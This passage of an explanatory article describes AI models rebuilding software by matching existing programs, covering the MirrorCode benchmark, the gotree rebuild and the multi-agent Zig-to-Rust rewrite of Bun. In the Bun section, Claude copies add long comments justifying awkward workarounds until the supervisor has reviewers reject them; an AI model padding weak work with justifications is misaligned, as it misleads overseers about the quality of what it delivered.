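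The hidden tests catch common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 tests, 340 of them hidden, and a copy passes all the visible ones but gives the wrong output on 1% of other inputs. If the hidden tests are a random sample of those inputs, the copy passes with probability

0.99³⁴⁰ ≈ 3%

If it is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, the probability is about 71%. Exact matching therefore allows some false positives, though a model can reduce them by running the original program on as many extra inputs as time allows.

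Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, which has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. This took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, and Epoch considers them nearly perfect, although they formally failed because they got one unusual case wrong in a command for editing dates.

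Opus 4.7 had the best overall score when the benchmark launched, 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The 19-day run cost $2,600. The benchmark's developers, quoted in Import AI (2026), estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

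Some of this success may come from memory, because the originals are open source and the models have probably seen their code. Epoch looked for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed to rebuild some that had them. This suggests that memory does not explain most of the results, though Epoch can't rule out that it helped.

Epoch's leaderboard now leaves out the small programs and allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so its scores are not comparable with the 56%. Newer models have also done well on a related benchmark, in which they rewrite working programs in another language. At the end of October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) with 69.8%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. Sonnet 5.5 averaged three hours and 20 minutes and $46 per test.

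An existing program is a strong verifier because it gives an answer for every input it accepts, including ones that nobody thought to test. It also settles questions on which reasonable people might disagree. Microsoft Excel, for example, treats 1900 as a leap year because Microsoft copied the mistake from an earlier spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, so that the two programs would agree on dates. A faithful copy of Excel would have to accept 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. Running the original program shows what it does, but people have to decide whether a new program should do the same.

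### Rewriting Bun

Software that people depend on can be rebuilt in a similar way, with more supervision. Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how copies of Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

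The models had the source code this time, as well as an unusually good test suite. Its roughly 60,000 tests make over a million separate checks on each main type of computer. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

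Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults, seeing only the change and not the writer's reasoning. In one case, the new code handed a connection to another library to close later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing copy found that it could crash the program.

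For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. When Claude began adding long comments to justify awkward workarounds, for example, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

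The tests made over a million checks but still missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, the code inside an assertion (a check that something is true) always runs, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that is left out of the released program. One of these assertions contained a step that updated a list of files, so a feature for reloading web pages worked in the developers' test version but sometimes failed for users.

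The original could not be used to check everything Sumner wanted, because the rewrite was meant to remove its crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler did part of that job. For example, it rejects code that could use memory after freeing it, except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe, which contain about 4% of the new code. For this class of mistakes, it works like a proof checker. The new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version.

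### When there is no original

Much everyday programming falls between copying a program and inventing one. When a tax rule changes, a payroll program should give new results for the employees affected and the same results as before for everyone else. A developer can run both versions on last month's data and compare the results. The old program's output serves as a test for most of the new one's behaviour, so someone only has to specify what should change.

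Rebuilding programs could also provide training tasks. Almost any program that takes text and produces text can become a task without anyone writing tests for it, and *ProgramBench* already sets tasks like MirrorCode's for 200 open-source projects. Models would get long tasks that have reliable answers and resemble software people use. But once a copy matches its original, only its speed, size or clarity can improve. Models could write new programs for one another to rebuild, but nothing would keep those programs useful, and the tasks could drift away from software people use.

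When people disagree about what new software should do, they have no existing program to run to settle the question. Gotree's design decisions, such as which commands to include and what each should print, were made before any model tried to rebuild it. An early report on MirrorCode, quoted in *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, says that models can rebuild complex software "provided there is a detailed, checkable specification", but new projects seldom start with one.

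Models also do worse when their code is judged by people's standards instead of an exact match. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which a change fails if it has any fault that a project's maintainers would reject. On its 50 hardest tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. That score can't be compared directly with the 56% on MirrorCode, because Cognition chose the 50 tasks for their difficulty and stronger models have come out since. But it suggests that code can be hard to get right even when the job is much smaller than rebuilding a whole program.

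Faster programming can make it easier to decide what to build. Sumner did not expect the Rust version to work, and decided to keep it only after a few days, when most of the tests were passing. Nobody would have tried it if it had required a year's work from three engineers. A company could have a model build several versions of a new payroll program and see which one its staff prefer. The staff would still need time to find out what each version gets wrong, and some payroll mistakes show up only at the end of the tax year.
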